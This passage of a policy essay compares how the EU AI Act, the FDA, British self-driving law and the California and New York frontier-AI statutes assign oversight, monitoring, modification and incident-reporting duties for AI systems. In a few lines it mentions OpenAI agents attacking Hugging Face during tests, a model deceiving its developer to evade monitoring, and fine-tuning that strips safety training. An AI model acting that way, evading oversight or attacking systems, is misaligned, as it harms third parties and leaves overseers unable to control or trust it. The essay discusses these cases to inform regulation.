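The developer must also design the system so that a supervisor can understand its limits, resist automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system's performance, and appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities.

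Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that the Act's oversight rules bind developers and deployers together. The Act gives them different tasks, but he is right that neither can do much alone. A stop button is useless if an employer punishes people for pressing it. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the supervisor is or how anyone will enforce the duty. The Act does specify what the supervisor needs, but it doesn't clearly require the deployer to test whether the supervisor catches errors, which is the kind of evidence Green wanted.

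Developers must also carry out *post-market monitoring*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as collecting and reviewing experience of a system in use to find out whether it needs correction. Article 72 requires developers to do this "actively and systematically" over the system's lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*). Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, they should also study how the system interacts with other software, where relevant.

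Deployers hold much of the evidence, such as the late hospital data in Kopanitsa's study. Under the Act, developers may get data from deployers, and deployers must inform them "where relevant", but the Act doesn't list what a hospital has to send. Since deployers must monitor a system according to its instructions, a careful developer could use the instructions to specify what to send, such as a monthly comparison of findings with later diagnoses.

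If a developer has reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and tell deployers. It also has to report serious incidents to the authorities:

- within 15 days of learning of one, in most cases;
- within 10 days if somebody has died;
- within two days if there is serious disruption to critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

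Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool can count, though it does not under the new product liability directive. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of such breaches, because device law already covers deaths and injuries.

National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market. Except for medical devices, the European Commission's AI Office does this instead when one company, or companies in the same group, built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets the Office inspect such companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of their average daily income or turnover.

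### When a change makes a new system

A high-risk system needs a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires another one after a substantial modification, even if the deployer keeps the system and nobody sells it again. A change is a substantial modification if:

1. it happens after release;
2. the developer didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment; and
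3. it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or changes the purpose for which it was assessed.

The exemption for planned changes also covers systems that keep learning. If the software of Matthias's lift company counted as high-risk, the company could still let it learn new traffic patterns without a new assessment each time. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the company would have to determine those changes beforehand and assess them at the start. It would need to show which changes were possible and that they were acceptable, but it wouldn't have to predict each movement of a lift.

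Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a maker's duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists other ways to become a provider, such as building an agent to sift CVs or putting one's own brand on somebody else's high-risk system, which can be done without writing any software.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses the software to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification.

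Other changes in the same example are harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the unchanged software for all its jobs, including senior ones.
- It retrains the software every year on recent applications, which slightly changes the results for different demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the pass mark through a menu that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly changes the accuracy.

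In each case, much depends on how broadly the developer described future changes at the start, so the developer has a reason to describe them very broadly. For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the developer carries out its own assessment, so it may in effect write its own exemption. The Commission could prevent this by requiring limits specific enough for an outsider to check, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups.

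A series of small updates can also do real damage without any one of them being substantial, for example if each makes the hiring tool slightly less accurate for older applicants. CERRE suggests periodically assessing the updates together. This would cost more, but a developer that monitors its system properly should already have most of the figures.

A system can fail even though nobody has changed it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a different company's software uses that score to trigger alarms on the ward. The first company then updates its software to improve its estimates for elderly patients. Because the company planned the update, no new assessment is needed, but the ward software now receives scores unlike those in its tests and may miss patients who are getting worse. Under the Commission's draft guidelines,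 authorities should treat linked systems as one when deciding whether they are high-risk. Solving this problem would require a similar approach to updates.

When a hospital or employer becomes the provider, the original developer has to cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaking this duty, which is an improvement by the handover rule because the new provider needs this knowledge. But the developer can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE also finds that someone who modifies a system has no direct duty to tell its original developer. A developer that doesn't know about the change can't warn anyone that its next update may conflict with it.

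### People who modify general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission says that somebody who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it compares computing power:

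computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, for example, the threshold is 10²⁴. If someone can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that carries systemic risk (meaning it could do large-scale harm) and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

This test is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model on its own letters will fall far below the threshold. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove much of a model's safety training. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could still consider a modification's effects. If it relies mostly on computing power, it will miss some of the most harmful modifications.

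Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Many follow a voluntary code of practice that explains how. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how the code divides responsibility for risk within a company. Under the code, developers assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. They must also give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. These measures could have helped OpenAI's staff pass on their early warnings about the agents.

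It is less clear how far the Act applies before release. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI might argue that the exemption covered its tests before the attack on Hugging Face, though its agents were acting on real computers. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

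An agent can also start doing high-risk work after release without anyone having chosen it for that work. For example, an employer might give its staff a general-purpose agent, which then begins ranking job applicants as part of a larger task, though neither the developer nor the employer chose it for hiring. CERRE points out that the rule about changing a system's purpose fits this case badly because it assumes that somebody decided on the new purpose.

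### The new dates and who can wait

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. They will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In May 2026, Data Protection Report reported that only three standards were available as drafts for public comment and that most of the others were still in preparation.

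The Omnibus didn't postpone the rules on post-market monitoring and incident reports, which are in a different chapter, but they can have little effect before the new dates because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans.

Systems already on the market get more time. A company that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption has no general end date, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

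This exemption rewards developers for not changing their designs. A company that wants to replace a badly designed hiring tool has to go through the full procedure, while a competitor that keeps selling a bad tool doesn't. Kopanitsa's findings about unchanged systems make this more worrying. Making every old system illegal overnight would be unfair, but a fixed end date for private users as well would have reduced the problem.

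### Planning changes with the FDA

An American manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a medical device that carries more than a low risk. It needs permission again for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This could make retraining AI software slow, so in 2022 Congress allowed *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer submits its planned changes along with the device, and the FDA reviews both. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can later make those changes without asking again.

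The FDA's guidance for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. For the X-ray software, they might look like this:

1. **Planned changes.** The company says that it will retrain the software once a year on images from new scanners, to find broken bones in adults more accurately. It describes each change specifically enough for the FDA to assess it.
2. **Test protocol.** The company explains how it will collect images, retrain the software, test it and send out the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. For example, the new version might have to find at least as many fractures as the old one in wrists, ankles and hips separately, on images that nobody used for training.
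3. **Impact assessment.** The company compares the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes could affect each other, and shows how the tests will control the risks. One risk is that better results on wrists could hide worse results on ankles.

Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of scanner, and the company retrains the software on the scanner's images. If the new version passes every test, the company can release it under the plan. The company then keeps a record of the results and tells users what has changed. If the new version is worse on ankles than the old one, it fails, and the company can't release it under the plan.

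This plan covers only adults, so the company would need to go back to the FDA to extend the software to children, even if the children's version did well in its own tests.

This is a better arrangement than the EU's exemption for hiring tools, because an outside body reviews the plan and an update can fail the tests. The tests would have caught the imaginary update that improved performance on wrists but worsened it on ankles. The arrangement also lets a developer fix a weakness quickly. But a plan controls only the changes that the manufacturer makes. The manufacturer can detect other problems, such as a hospital's late data or doctors who have stopped looking carefully, only by also monitoring the software in use.

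### What American recalls and reports reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. It linked 60 of them, about 6 per cent, to 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

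Such early recalls are unlikely to result from years of drift. They suggest that testing before release often missed faults. The researchers also found that recalled devices were more likely to lack reported clinical validation. Publicly traded companies made about 53 per cent of the devices but had more than 90 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead to early launches, but large companies may also have more users to notice faults.

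American regulators use the word "recall" for many corrections, including software updates, so a hospital may be able to keep using a recalled device. The devices outside the 6 per cent may not work well, because no one can recall a product until someone notices a problem.

Some device problems are hard to notice through the FDA's reporting system. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but not malfunctions. If a device misses a fracture and nobody knows about it, the error can't be reported.

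Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports of harm or malfunction for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, little more than one per device. A handful of products accounted for most of the reports. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might concern the AI itself. Another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell. Reports like these can reveal a broken sensor, but they can't show that a model's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, because nobody reports how many cases the model got right.

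The FDA can order manufacturers to study some devices after release and to recall a device that is likely to cause serious harm or death. But it doesn't routinely require makers of AI devices to keep measuring the devices' accuracy in hospitals. In September 2025 it asked the public how this could be done. Some software also falls outside its review. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, had no FDA authorisation.

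### Responsibility for self-driving cars in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road. This company, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is typically the manufacturer or the software developer. It must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and can meet its obligations. The vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

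Some of these vehicles will need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. While the car is driving itself, she can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the authorities deal with the company. She is still responsible for other things, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

The car can prompt her to take over, but it must give her enough time. She loses her protection when that time runs out, but the car must still be able to deal safely with her failure to respond. A warning as late as the one in Tempe could hardly give her enough time. For journeys without a user-in-charge, such as driverless taxi trips, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle.

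The government must keep checking whether authorised vehicles drive safely and legally, and publish a report every year. It can demand information from the company, fine it, order it to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Hiding safety information from the government is a crime, and senior managers can be guilty of it too. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without deciding who is to blame. If a car injures someone while driving itself, its insurer normally pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

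Of these laws, the British one fits the handover rule best. The company keeps responsibility for the driving because it knows the software and can change it. The person in the seat becomes responsible only after she has had a fair chance to take control of the car.

But her protection applies only to authorised vehicles. Someone supervising a test car in Britain, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe, couldn't rely on it. Nor could a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, because that system assists her and leaves her responsible. The Act does make it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could make people think the car drives itself, which addresses part of the victims' complaint in the Benavides case.

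Parliament left many details to later regulations, including much of what companies will have to report. In 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody can rely on the user-in-charge's immunity until then, and it is too early to know how well the government will supervise updates.

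### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety plans and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally.

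New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident.

Both laws can apply to models that a company hasn't released, which makes them useful where product rules are weakest. But their definitions of an incident are narrow. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Under this definition, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, although most people would want a regulator to hear about it.

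Neither state requires developers to get approval for a model or its updates, or has an equivalent of the British power to withdraw an authorisation. A state can fine a company that fails to report, but it mostly leaves developers to decide whether to pause a model.

The time limits also start only when a company learns of an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have done little to shorten the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, because for most of that time neither company knew it had anything to report.
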